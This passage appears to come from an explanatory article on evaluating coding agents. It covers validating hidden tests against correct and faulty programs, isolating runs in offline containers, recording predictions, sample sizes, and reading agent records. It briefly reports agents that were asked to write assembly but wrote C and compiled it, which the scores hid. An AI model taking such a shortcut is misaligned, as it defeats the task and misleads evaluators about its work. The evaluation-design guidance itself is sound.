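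Each task needs hidden tests to check the agent's code and several faulty versions of the program to check the agent's tests. The team can take the faults from its own bug history. It should choose requests that specify the names and inputs of the functions involved, or the agent's tests won't run on the team's versions. The score for the agent's tests is the share of faulty versions they catch, leaving out any test that fails on the correct program.

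Before using the hidden tests, the team should run them on the correct program, which must pass, and on each faulty one, which must fail. In Endoh's benchmark, this check would have exposed both the wrong path and the test that couldn't fail. Starting every run in a fresh container would have stopped one agent's link from affecting the next run. The container should have no internet access and no record of later changes to the code.

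The model, effort level and scaffold version should stay the same. Everyone involved should also write down what they expect, how confident they are, and what result would change their practice. Before his language comparison, Luu wrote that he was 60% confident that languages with static types, which are checked before the program runs, would do somewhat better at the ultra effort level. The results were inconclusive, but he would call that guess wrong if he had to decide. Without the note, he might easily have remembered his prediction differently.

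With five runs of each task under each prompt, the team would have 200 runs, enough to detect a difference in pass rate of about 20 points but not 5. If it can do more runs, adding new tasks usually helps more than repeating the old ones.

Finally, someone has to read the records of what the agents did. Max Bittker told Luu that he spends most of his effort on evaluations reading these records and deciding whether to fix the prompt, the environment or the scoring. In an early version of Luu's language comparison, agents that were supposed to write assembly, the processor's low-level language, instead wrote C and used a compiler to translate it. The scores didn't reveal this because they were similar to those for other languages.

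The readers should not know which prompt produced which tests, and the set should include a few human-written tests, just as METR's maintainers were given some human-written patches. If the readers can't tell the two groups of agent-written tests apart and the scores are about equal, the team can leave the paragraph out of its prompt.
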